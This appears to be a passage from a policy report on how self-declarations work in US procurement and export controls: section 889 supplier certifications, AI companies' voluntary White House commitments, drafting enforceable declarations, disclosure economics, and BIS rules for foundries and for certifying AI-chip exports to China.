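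The General Services Administration (GSA) runs an online catalogue from which agencies buy. Between November 2018 and February 2022, its staff searched the catalogue nine times for keywords that might indicate banned products, including products from the Russian software company Kaspersky, which are banned under an earlier law. The searches flagged 2,787 items on 131 contracts. The staff checked these and concluded that 32 items on 23 contracts were banned. GSA's inspector general found in *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (GSA OIG, 2023) that in all 23 cases the supplier had declared that it had no banned items.

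The 23 cases show that the declarations gave GSA no warning, since none of these suppliers disclosed its banned items. They do not show that all such declarations are false, because the auditors started with contracts that contained banned items, so any supplier on the list that had declared none was certain to be wrong. The auditors also examined 34 contracts themselves and found banned items on the price lists of four, or 12%. Even if they drew these contracts at random, a sample of that size is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 27%.

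Some of the false declarations look like carelessness, but others are harder to excuse. Two of the four suppliers still had banned products on their price lists after GSA had found the products and hidden them from its website. One supplier uploaded a banned product several times between August 2020 and September 2021, after GSA had found it in a search. A senior GSA official told the auditors that compliance was solely the supplier's responsibility. Nobody checks the product when officials and suppliers each treat the declaration as the other's responsibility.

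But many honest suppliers can't know the answer. Unlike a Danish plumber, who knows what his customers paid him, a shop that resells security cameras may not know who made the circuit board inside. *Telecommunications* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives several reasons. Manufacturers are reluctant to reveal their suppliers. Companies put their own brand on equipment that another firm made. There is no complete official list of the five companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, and any list would soon be out of date because companies change their names and buy and sell one another.

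In 2019, Pentagon staff searched the department's network for surveillance cameras and recorders and found more than 300 made by one of the five named companies. When they included known subsidiaries and affiliates, and firms that had admitted selling relabelled equipment, the total rose to about 1,500. A supplier that checked only for the five names could sincerely declare that it sold nothing banned and still be wrong about most of the affected products.

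The rules make some allowance for this ignorance. DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), which put the second part of section 889 into effect, asked suppliers for a declaration about the equipment they use. According to *Section 889 Compliance*, a guide from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, this declaration requires a "reasonable inquiry" but no audit. A supplier that searches its own records and finds nothing has therefore met the requirement, even if it has a Huawei router that the records don't list. This is fairer to the supplier, but the government learns only what is in the supplier's records, which may not match the equipment it has.

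Some signers know they are lying. Aventura, an American company, sold Chinese surveillance equipment to the US government while claiming to have made it itself. The paperwork for its cameras would have looked much like an honest reseller's. The Treasury did not know it was using some of this equipment until a criminal investigation by several agencies revealed it. Prosecutors charged Aventura in 2019, and it pleaded guilty in 2024.

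Competitors sometimes have a motive to check declarations that officials don't. Washington Technology's *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* (2023) describes a purchase of Lenovo computers by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department had said it would accept suppliers' own certifications, and two rival bidders formally protested that it should have investigated whether the computers complied. But this was one of only a few protests to involve section 889.

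Some declarations were false, but the ban may still have worked. When GAO asked six agencies to search their networks or inventories in late 2025, four found no banned equipment, the Pentagon found three devices and the Department of Energy found one possible case. GAO limited the searches to the five named companies because no full list of their subsidiaries was available. The searches also can't show whether the declarations kept equipment out or whether agencies and reputable suppliers would have avoided Huawei anyway once the law named it.

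The planned US ban on certain Chinese chips will have all these difficulties, and they will be more severe. Starting in December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 will stop agencies from buying products that contain chips from three Chinese makers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The ban has not begun, so there is no evidence yet about the accuracy of suppliers' declarations under it. But a camera has a label on the outside, while a single server can contain hundreds of chips from dozens of suppliers, and most companies that sell servers have never opened the chip packages to see who made the silicon inside.

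### AI companies' promises to the White House

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored how well the companies had kept these commitments. They turned these into a detailed checklist and gave points for actions they could confirm from public information. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

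A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company can guard its model weights well without publishing how, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Apple also signed a year later than the first companies. The commitments themselves are often too vague to make clear what a company would have to do to fulfil them. A supplier that sells a Huawei router after certifying that it sells none has made a false statement, but it is much harder to say when a company has failed to invest enough in security.

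A high score doesn't prove that the promise made any difference. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results without any commitment to the White House. To measure the promise's effect, researchers would need to compare the companies with similar ones that promised nothing, or with their own earlier behaviour. The trial in Gujarat has the same limitation, since Duflo and colleagues compared two ways of auditing factories and had no group of factories without audits. It shows that better checks made the reports more truthful, but not whether the old reports achieved anything.

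Whether a declaration is true doesn't determine whether it has any effect. A cloud company that never wanted military customers can truthfully promise to refuse them without changing what it does. A false declaration can still be useful if it gives prosecutors written evidence of a lie, which is one reason defence contractors worry about their scores.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty about the AI companies to a design flaw in the commitments. The companies made their promises in public, but nobody created a way to monitor them or report the results publicly. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse already included some of the improvements the researchers recommend.

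## The parts of a declaration and what each one does

The AI companies' promises to the White House were often too vague for anyone to tell when a company had broken one. Whoever drafts a declaration can avoid this, because its wording determines what an investigator will later have to prove. Suppose a cloud company in Norway, Example Cloud, wants to buy AI chips, and the exporter asks it to sign a statement about its customers. Here are a weak and a strong version of that statement, both invented.

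> Weak version: To the best of our knowledge, we do not provide significant computing power to Chinese customers.

> A strong version would read: "On 1 March 2027, Example Cloud provided computing power only to the 14 customers on the attached list. None of these customers or their ultimate parents is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. We checked each one against its company register and latest accounts, and will keep copies for five years. We will report any new customer or change of ownership within ten days."

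A year later, investigators discover that a Singapore company renting 1,000 H100s from Example Cloud belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen. If Example Cloud signed the weak version, its lawyers can argue that the customer is Singaporean, that 1,000 chips are not significant in a data centre with 50,000, and that nobody at Example Cloud knew about the parent. Prosecutors have to defeat all three arguments. If it signed the strong version, prosecutors need only the list and a document showing where the parent was headquartered on 1 March. If Example Cloud left the customer off the list, its own invoices would prove the list false. If the customer arrived in June, Example Cloud broke its promise to report new customers.

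Official texts can be as vague as the weak version. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not define "remote access" in its November 2026 rule. BIS also told data centres to get a licence if they already provide "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies, but did not define "significant". It probably meant the rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. A company that drafts its own form would do better to state that threshold than to write "significant".

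### The signer and the claim

The strong version should end with the name and position of an officer who can see the customer records. The officer's position makes it harder for Example Cloud to claim later that a junior employee signed without permission. A firm gains little by choosing a signer who knows nothing, since an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, according to BIS's know-your-customer guidance (*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, as it stood in early 2026). A signature from a shell company with no staff or assets is worth less, so a careful drafter would ask the parent company to sign as well.

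The verb in the claim can matter as much as the figures. In the introduction to its January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), BIS wrote that an exporter must certify that the Chinese buyer will use rigorous KYC procedures. The binding text requires only that the exporter obtain a description of the buyer's procedures and send it to BIS. If the buyer describes excellent procedures and then ignores them, an exporter that signed the introduction's wording has certified something false, while one that signed the binding wording has done everything this clause required. The second exporter could still be in trouble under another clause, in which it confirms that no military user will get remote access.

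### How much the signer has to know

Example Cloud knows who its customers are, but it learns about their owners from registers, accounts and the customers themselves. A declaration therefore needs to settle what happens if the company makes an honest mistake about them. The table compares four ways of stating that a customer has no Chinese owner.

| Wording | If there is a Chinese owner, when is the signer at fault? | What does the signer gain by checking? |
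|---|---|---|
| "The customer has no Chinese owner" (strict) | Always | A chance to avoid signing a false statement |
| "After reasonable inquiry, we found no Chinese owner" | If it skipped sensible checks or ignored what they revealed | Protection, even if the checks miss the owner |
| "We know of no Chinese owner", using the EAR's definition of knowledge | If it knew, or was aware of a high probability | Little, unless it has seen warning signs |
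| "We know of no Chinese owner", meaning actual knowledge only | Only if it really knew | Nothing, and it may learn something unwelcome |

The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" could have either of the last two meanings. BIS proposed rewording the EAR's definition of "knowledge" in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), and planned to specify that the definition did not apply to certifications of this kind. A drafter who wants the broader meaning should write it into the form.

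Strict wording is the easiest to enforce. The EAR (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) prohibit a company from making any false or misleading certification to BIS, directly or through someone else, and the prohibition does not mention what the company knew. BIS's more lenient guidance lets exporters repeat what a customer told them unless they have seen a warning sign. But the guidance has a disclaimer that it does not change or interpret the regulations, so a cautious exporter may not want to rely on it.

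Example Cloud's strong version is strict about where each customer's parent company has its headquarters, so Example Cloud would be responsible even if a customer gave it forged financial records that would have fooled anyone. It may be fairer to use strict wording for facts that the signer controls, such as which customers have accounts, and to require only a reasonable inquiry into the rest.

How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the signer. In its 2004 proposal, BIS expected a more thorough inquiry from a manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment to a familiar industry than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. By that reasoning, a server maker that designs a cluster for one customer should find out far more about the customer than a shop that sells it a single server.

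### After the signature

When a statement turns out to be false, records help investigators work out whether Example Cloud or its customer lied. If the file contains a convincing forgery, Example Cloud appears to have been deceived. If the file is empty, the company's claim to have checked was false, which is much easier to prove than what anyone knew. BIS now expects suppliers to keep records of a foreign data centre's KYC checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

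Facts about customers also go out of date. Without a duty to report changes, Example Cloud could sign a true statement and accept a forbidden customer the next day. The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a new licence if a data centre later starts renting large amounts of computing power to restricted-country companies, even though the chips haven't moved. The duty falls on whoever owns or operates the data centre, who will know about the change before the exporter does.

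If Example Cloud resells 500 of its chips, its promises do not bind the buyer. The exporter can require Example Cloud to get the same signed promise from that buyer, who must then get it from the next one. But the exporter normally has no contract with these buyers, so it depends on each seller to enforce the promise against its own customer.

Giving the next holder a notice is simpler but weaker. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient that certain later uses will require one. The recipient can't claim afterwards that it didn't know about the restriction, but it hasn't agreed to anything. Katten recommends that data centres go further in contracts with their own customers by banning resale and use by restricted-country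 companies, and by reserving the right to audit a customer, suspend its service or end the contract.

None of this gives US officials access to a building in Norway, so the EAR deal with access in the statement that a validated end-user must sign. A validated end-user is a foreign company that BIS approves in advance, so that suppliers can send it certain goods without applying for a licence each time. In the copy of the EAR on CustomsMobile, the company accepts limits on how it uses the goods, promises to keep records and agrees to on-site reviews by US officials. If it later refuses a review, it breaks that promise, and BIS can act on the refusal without proving what was inside the building. In November 2026, BIS abolished a version of this status for data centres but kept the general one.

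### When silence counts as bad news

A declaration also needs a consequence for refusing to sign. If Example Cloud can decline and still get its chips, companies with something to hide will decline, and so will honest ones that want to avoid the trouble. BIS, for example, applies a presumption against exporters that leave out the January 2026 certifications.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when sellers know how good their products are and can prove it, buyers can get them to disclose voluntarily by treating silence as bad news. The same argument applies to data centres. Suppose the share of computing power they rent to restricted-country companies varies evenly from 0% to 100% across data centres. Each data centre knows its share and can prove it at no cost, and exporters prefer customers with low shares.

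If every data centre stays silent, exporters assume that each one has the average share, 50%. A data centre at 20% would look better if it disclosed, and so would all the others below 50%. Once they do, the silent ones range from 50% to 100%, so exporters assume 75%. Data centres between 50% and 75% now gain by disclosing too. The assumption rises to 87.5%, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst have no reason to disclose.

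Unravelling stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose that it costs a data centre as much as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share that exporters believe it has. If everyone above a share *t* stays silent, exporters assume the midpoint, (*t* + 100)/2. A data centre exactly at *t* could lower their estimate by (100 − *t*)/2 if it disclosed. It will be indifferent when this equals the cost:

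(100 − *t*)/2 = 10, so *t* = 80.

So all data centres above 80% stay silent, and exporters can't tell them apart. If the cost is 25 points, half of all data centres stay silent.

It also stops early if some honest data centres can't answer, perhaps because their customers won't reveal who owns them. Suppose that this is true of one in five, and that their shares average 50%, like everyone else's. The silent group now contains these data centres as well as any others with shares above some cut-off *x*, written as a fraction. A data centre at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so *x* must equal the average share of the silent group:

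*x* = [0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (1 − *x*) × (1 + *x*)/2] ÷ [0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *x*)].

The solution is about 0.69, so any data centre with a share above 69% can hide among the ones that can't answer. The presumption in BIS's November 2026 rule prevents this because it covers data centres that can't answer as well as those that refuse to, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. As a result, some honest data centres may lose their supply of chips because of their customers' secrecy.

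The argument fails if nobody can check the answers. A data centre at 90% would then claim to be at 0%, and the penalty for silence would encourage it to lie. The only firms that stay silent might be scrupulous ones that refuse to sign what they can't confirm. Treating silence as bad news should therefore work well for claims about a chip's speed, which a laboratory can measure, but poorly for a claim that no customer is secretly working for a military.

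Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that the audience wants to know the truth. A buyer who suspects that a product is bad will refuse to pay full price, but an exporter who suspects a bad customer may still want the sale. A legal presumption helps because the exporter can no longer treat a refusal to answer as a harmless oversight.

### Firms that prefer not to ask

Suppose an exporter thinks there is a 30% chance that its customer is hiding a Chinese parent company. If the law punishes only actual knowledge, the exporter has nothing to gain by asking. It would make the sale anyway if the answer were reassuring, and a worrying answer would force it to give up the sale or knowingly break the law. The more prosecutors have to prove about what a firm knew, the more the firm can gain by keeping its staff ignorant.

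The EAR reduce this advantage by counting awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge. NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement in which BIS relied on this part of the definition instead of actual knowledge alone, and calls that an escalation. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the wording has been in the EAR since 1996 and in the US law against foreign bribery since 1988, where it helps prosecutors pursue companies that pay bribes through agents.

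A 30% suspicion is probably not a "high probability", however. In 2004 BIS proposed putting "more likely than not" in the definition, arguing that companies already took "high probability" to mean that. The exporter's 30% would fall short of that standard too.

BIS partly fills this gap by requiring exporters to investigate warning signs, or "red flags". For example, a customer may turn down routine installation, offer cash for very expensive goods, or name a freight company as the final destination. If there are no red flags, and no other rule requires an inquiry, BIS does not expect an exporter to "go behind" what its customer says. If there is a red flag, the exporter has to look into it. If it ships without being able to explain the red flag, it risks being found to have known about any violation.

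A firm can't escape this duty by telling its sales staff not to discuss what customers will do with the goods. BIS calls that self-blinding and usually counts it as an aggravating factor. A customer's signed promise doesn't cancel a red flag either. BIS's list includes the example of a customer who declares that it won't make advanced chips but orders equipment with little other use.

Some firms learn very little about their customers even though they aren't deliberately avoiding the information. A distributor that takes orders through a website may never see a red flag, because it never meets its customers or installs their equipment. Regulators can address this by requiring firms to ask the questions, as BIS has now done for suppliers of data centres.

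They could also reward firms for asking. In 2004, BIS proposed protecting firms from enforcement if they reported red flags before shipping, explained how they had resolved them, and withheld nothing. In later guidance, BIS instead tells firms that still have doubts to abandon the sale or submit the facts, for instance in a licence application. A firm that asks and gets a worrying answer will therefore lose time or money, while a competitor that asks less might not.

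### What honest signers pay

BIS estimated that its January 2026 rule would bring in 100 more licence applications a year and create 28.3 hours of extra paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. An exporter could hardly read the certification in that time, and it must also collect evidence about American chip supplies, a list of the buyer's remote users and a description of the buyer's physical security. In *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects licences to go to exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply".

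Delay can burden a firm more than the paperwork does. Under the 2004 proposal, BIS expected to answer most reports of red flags within 45 days, and firms could not apply for a licence for the same sale while they waited. A customer in a hurry might buy from another seller that had reported nothing.

Honest signers can also be wrong about the law. Even before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters in a restricted country. Holland & Knight report that BIS then announced that these words had always covered chips in someone else's data centre, if a restricted-country company had bought them or was using more than half of the computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. An exporter that read the words more narrowly and certified that its sale needed no licence may have signed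 a false statement even though it knew all the facts.

Lawyers who fear such mistakes tend to write long, heavily qualified forms and use them everywhere. Katten advises lenders to demand more assurances from data centres too, so Example Cloud might sign much the same statement for its chip supplier and its bank. The bank's involvement could help, since a lender that can call in a loan has its own reason to check. But a compliance officer who receives the same paragraph from every customer will soon stop reading it. The list of 14 customers in the strong version is harder to copy from last year's form, and the officer is more likely to notice a missing name.

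## What chip designers declare to foundries

A foundry relies on its customers to say how fast their chips will be and who will use them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the largest foundry, makes Nvidia's AI chips and many of the processors in phones. If a customer describes a fast chip as a slower one, or orders it on behalf of someone else, TSMC may end up supplying a company that US rules forbid it to supply.

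### TSMC's silicon in a Huawei processor

This seems to have happened with Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips, took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found silicon from TSMC. TSMC had said that it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when US rules began to require a licence. Press reports traced the silicon to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei.

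In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on its Entity List, which names companies that exporters need a licence to supply. Reuters reported that April, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more after a US investigation. These events do not establish that TSMC broke the law, or show what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip. A laboratory exposed the problem by examining a finished processor after the chips had reached Huawei. TSMC's paperwork had not exposed it.

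### Why a foundry can't easily check a chip's speed

BIS had tried to help foundries with a rule in October 2023. Under that rule, foundries were to treat a design as a red flag, whatever the customer said about its performance, if the finished product would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that most large AI chips use.

BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance limits. The red flag did not cover those chips, and a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package it into a faster product. Packaging encloses one or more dies, the bare pieces of silicon, in a finished component.

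### Every advanced chip starts as a suspect

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued that January starts from the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows. If a logic chip (one that calculates rather than stores data) is made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, the bureau presumes that it is a controlled data centre chip. It presumes the same of any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. Foundries have used such processes for about a decade, so the presumption covers ordinary phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips.

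BIS puts these chips in category 3A090.a, which is meant for much faster ones. The category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A phone processor's TPP is normally far lower, but its foundry must still rebut the presumption or follow the licence rules for AI chips.

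The presumption applies only to foundries and to the firms that package and test chips for them. The January 2025 rule allows them to rebut it with a statement from one of these companies:

| Who makes the statement | What the statement must show | Position since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as authorised | TPP and performance density are below the limits | Still available |
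| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and Country Group D:5 | Transistor count is below the limit | Not available for designers tied to certain countries |
| A packaging firm on BIS's approved list | Transistor count is below the limit | Not available for designers tied to certain countries |

The initial list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. Another company can apply by sending BIS details of its ownership and the advanced chips it expects to make. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a statement that it will follow the rules, and the company must agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Officials from several agencies then examine its record. Companies from restricted countries can't apply, because BIS reasons that they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

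A designer can count as authorised without any such review if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or a Country Group A:1 or A:5 country (mostly close US partners) and has no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also agree to give the foundry information for quarterly reports to BIS, which list the designer's advanced chips and how many the foundry sold to it.

With each report, the foundry sends a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some questions, such as whether the designer lacks a website or is paying more than the market price, would catch a careless front company. Another is whether the designer shares managers or technical leaders with a company on a US restricted list. This is a better test for a disguised Huawei order, because it is harder to hide a team of engineers than to build a website. Any "yes" the foundry can't explain is a red flag.

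The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorised status to be temporary. Originally, from 13 April 2026, a designer would have needed to apply for approval to keep its status, and would have lost it 180 days after applying unless BIS had approved it. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (BIS, 2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. A designer that applied on the last day would lose its status at the end of June 2027 if BIS had not approved it by then. The wording makes no exception for applications that BIS is still reviewing.

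### Counting transistors

Two of the three routes depend on how many transistors the finished product has. Under the January 2025 rule, the approximate count for a die is

transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres.

The foundry or packaging firm adds up the transistor counts for all the advanced logic dies in the finished package, and the total must be below 30 billion. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no higher limit for 2028, so a cautious foundry would apply the 30 billion limit that year.

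Suppose that a foundry's process can fit 100 million transistors in a square millimetre, which is an invented but realistic figure, and that a customer orders a die of 250 square millimetres. The count is

250 × 100 million = 25 billion.

If the foundry packages this die on its own in Taiwan, it can attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the presumption no longer applies. If it puts two of the dies in one package, the total is 50 billion and the presumption still applies. The 2023 red flag would not have covered even the two-die product, because it applied only above 50 billion.

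If the customer wants to take the bare dies to a packaging firm that is not on BIS's list, no party whose declaration BIS accepts can state how many dies will go into each package. Unless the designer is approved or authorised, the foundry must then treat each die as a controlled chip, even though it has only 25 billion transistors.

The formula gives the most transistors that could fit on the die, and real designs usually have fewer. For a die of 320 square millimetres, it gives 32 billion, just over the basic limit. The foundry may then run standard design software on the layout file to get a closer estimate. If that estimate is 29 billion, the chip passes with or without HBM. If it is still 32 billion, the chip passes only without HBM, and only from 2027.

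Transistor count is a crude measure of a chip's speed. A large processor for laptops or network equipment can have more than 30 billion transistors and still be of little use for training AI models. Its designer could show this with a datasheet only if the designer were approved or authorised. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose transistor count because foundries and packaging firms can verify it between them.

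Under a literal reading of one sentence in the rule's binding text, foundries would have to presume that chips below the transistor limits are controlled, but the introduction makes clear that BIS meant chips above them.

### Whose word counts

An ordinary exporter can usually accept what its customer says unless it sees a red flag. But under the January 2025 rule, a foundry that ships an advanced chip must hold a statement from a company that BIS has vetted, one that BIS trusts because of where it is headquartered, or one that can measure the finished product. Without such a statement, the foundry must treat the chip as controlled, however convincing the customer seems. Officials don't have to prove that anyone at the foundry was suspicious.

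The foundry and the packaging firm still earn money from the order, much like the auditors in Gujarat whom factories chose and paid. TSMC is also on the approved list of packaging firms. But lying about transistors is riskier than lying about last month's factory emissions, because anyone who gets hold of a chip after it is sold can open it and measure the dies, as TechInsights did with the Ascend. A large foundry would also lose far more than one audit fee if BIS stopped accepting its declarations.

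An approved designer's statement has less evidence behind it, because foundries can accept a datasheet without testing the chip. The system therefore depends on BIS having chosen honest designers. BIS expects foundries to keep checking these customers, and it can suspend or revoke an approval. But foundries don't have to include approved designers in their quarterly reports, so BIS doesn't learn from those reports how many chips the largest designers order.

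A true statement about a chip's transistors also doesn't show who is behind the order. A chip with 25 billion transistors could still be for Huawei, and a foundry that knew this would need a licence to supply it. To identify the real customer, BIS relies on the checks into ownership and staff, which are much easier to cheat than a measurement of silicon.

### What changed in November 2026

Under the January 2025 rule, a Chinese designer could not become approved or authorised, but it could still have a modest chip made at TSMC if TSMC or a listed packaging firm attested to the transistor count. According to The National Law Review, the November 2026 rule closes both routes to designers that are located in certain countries or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. These are the countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover various US security concerns, plus Indonesia, Malaysia,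 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

For a Chinese designer, the presumption is now almost impossible to rebut. If BIS still applies its earlier limits on who can become approved or authorised, a foundry would need a licence to make even a small phone processor for the designer on an advanced process, even if everyone involved agreed that it was not an AI chip. BIS says that the change gives it "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. BIS can now use the presumption to decide which Chinese designers can use the best foundries, as well as to check declarations about speed.

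Either a designer's location or its ownership can be enough to disqualify it from the two routes, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. A designer in Singapore loses them even if its parent is British, and a designer in Britain loses them if its parent is Singaporean. Foundries therefore have to recheck customers they had already cleared, and a designer that moves its headquarters or changes owners may lose a route it had been using.

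The November rule also requires a licence when a foundry or packaging firm ships an advanced chip (category 3A090.a) to any destination for a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 rule had relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which has since been rescinded. The new provision keeps a worldwide requirement only for these designers, the ones BIS knows least about.

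### Honest designers with the wrong address

Israel has many chip designers but is not in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, so a company headquartered there can't be authorised. Holland & Knight warn that these designers will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

Suppose a start-up in Tel Aviv designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and truthfully says so on its datasheet. Because the chip is above the limit, TSMC still needs a licence to ship the finished chips, even to a customer in the United States. If an authorised designer in Germany ordered an identical chip with an identical datasheet, this provision would not require a licence.

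The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it uses headquarters as a test because Taiwan and the countries in the two groups generally belong to international export control arrangements or have their own reasons to prevent diversion, and because their companies account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue. A foundry can also look up a company's headquarters much more easily than it can judge whether an unfamiliar company is honest. With thousands of orders and a small licensing staff, BIS needs some way to decide which companies to examine first.

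The location of a designer's headquarters is a poor guide to whether it is lying, and a dishonest buyer can choose that location. Before the deadline for applications, a new company in Poland with a hidden Chinese owner could become authorised without prior review by BIS if it fooled the foundry, while an established Israeli company with nothing to hide would need that review. The test therefore makes mistakes in both directions, and the honest company will find it harder to move its headquarters.

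Israeli designers can still apply for approval, since BIS excludes only companies tied to Macau and D:5 countries. That weakens the objection to vetting them, but not the objection to stopping their shipments while they wait. In January 2025, BIS told applicants that a refusal would not create a new licence requirement. Refusal mattered less when a company without approval could usually carry on as before. Now a designer of advanced chips that is neither approved nor authorised needs its foundry to obtain a licence.

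BIS could give Israeli applicants the same 180 days of authorised status that it offers applicants from favoured countries such as Poland, with the same quarterly reports and ownership questions. A dishonest designer might get some chips during that time, but BIS already accepts this risk with applicants from favoured countries.

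## What exporters certify when selling chips to China

A chip designer needs a licence to sell chips above a certain speed in China. Under its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case if the exporter makes nine certifications about the chips, American supply and the buyer. The chip must meet the TPP limit, and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips within these limits.

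The offer covers only chips that leave the United States for users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence if a seller ships the same chips to China from Taiwan, or sends them to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. An exporter can apply before its certifications are ready if it commits to submitting them before export. BIS can refuse a licence even when all nine certifications are in order.

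### The nine certifications

| | What the exporter certifies | Who knows the answer | What could disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number of units shipped to US users, and the chip's speed, memory, connections and peak power | The chip's designer | Sales ledgers, or a laboratory measurement |
| 2 | Sales to China will not delay US orders or take foundry capacity from US users | The exporter for orders, the foundry for capacity | A delayed US customer, or the foundry's order book |
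| 3 | Exports to China and Macau are at most 50% of US shipments | The exporter | Sales ledgers and export filings |
| 4 | The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, no blacklisted company is a party to the deal, and none of these will get remote access | The buyer and its cloud customers | Military contracts, ownership records or access logs |
| 5 | The exporter has obtained a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and sent it to BIS | The exporter | A missing description |
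| 6 | A list of intended remote users from China, Macau and six other countries | The buyer | A login or invoice for a user who is not on the list |
| 7 | If the buyer rents out the chips, model weights will not pass to undisclosed users, and barred parties will not get remote access to trained models | The buyer and its cloud customers | A stray copy of the weights, access logs or a witness |
| 8 | A description of the physical security at the buyer's site | The buyer | A visit to the site |
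| 9 | A qualified US laboratory will test every shipment before export | The exporter and the laboratory | A missing certificate, or a second test with a different result |

BIS calls all nine "certifications", but some of them commit the exporter to very little. For site security, the exporter must describe the buyer's security measures, but the rule sets no standard for them. An exporter that truthfully described weak security would meet this condition, though BIS could then refuse the licence.

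The list of remote users covers only those who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. A user in Dubai that conceals its Chinese parent will not appear on it. The rule also covers only "intended" users and sets no timetable for updating the list, although BIS can require updates as a condition of the licence.

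### Half of American sales

The third certification limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half the number of units shipped to US users since it went on sale. If 400,000 units have gone to US users, the limit is 200,000, so an exporter that has already sent 50,000 can apply to send another 150,000. The limit rises as the exporter ships more units to US users.

BIS expresses the cap in units in the introduction to the rule, but in aggregate TPP in the binding text. For a single model, the two come to the same thing, because the TPP of one chip appears on both sides:

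exports × TPP ≤ 0.5 × US shipments × TPP.

They could differ only if BIS let an exporter pool models of different speeds.

Outsiders have had to estimate the cap because they don't know how many H200s Nvidia has sold in the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, starts from an estimate of two million H200s sold worldwide. If 85% went to American customers, the cap would be 850,000. Adding AMD's chip brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* assumes that American customers bought around two million, which would make the cap about a million. The rule could also allow exports of older chips such as the H100, which CNAS estimates would raise the total to the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

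BIS is better placed than these analysts because the exporter has to give it the sales figure. Officials can compare the exports with customs filings and check the American sales against customers' invoices. They still need to find out where the chips ended up, since only those for use in the United States count. An American company might buy 10,000 chips and install them in Norway without the exporter knowing. If the exporter counted them as American sales, its limit would be 5,000 too high.

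### American orders first

The second certification is much harder to make honestly. An exporter promises not to fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It also certifies that production for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.

Chipmakers had little spare capacity in early 2026. CNAS points out that the H200 needs the same TSMC process and packaging lines as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. SK Hynix, which makes about 60% of the world's HBM, had already sold its output for the year. Selling H200s already in stock would require no more foundry capacity. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*, a Reuters report, put Nvidia's stock at 700,000 H200s. But Chinese companies had ordered more than two million, and Nvidia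 was increasing production.

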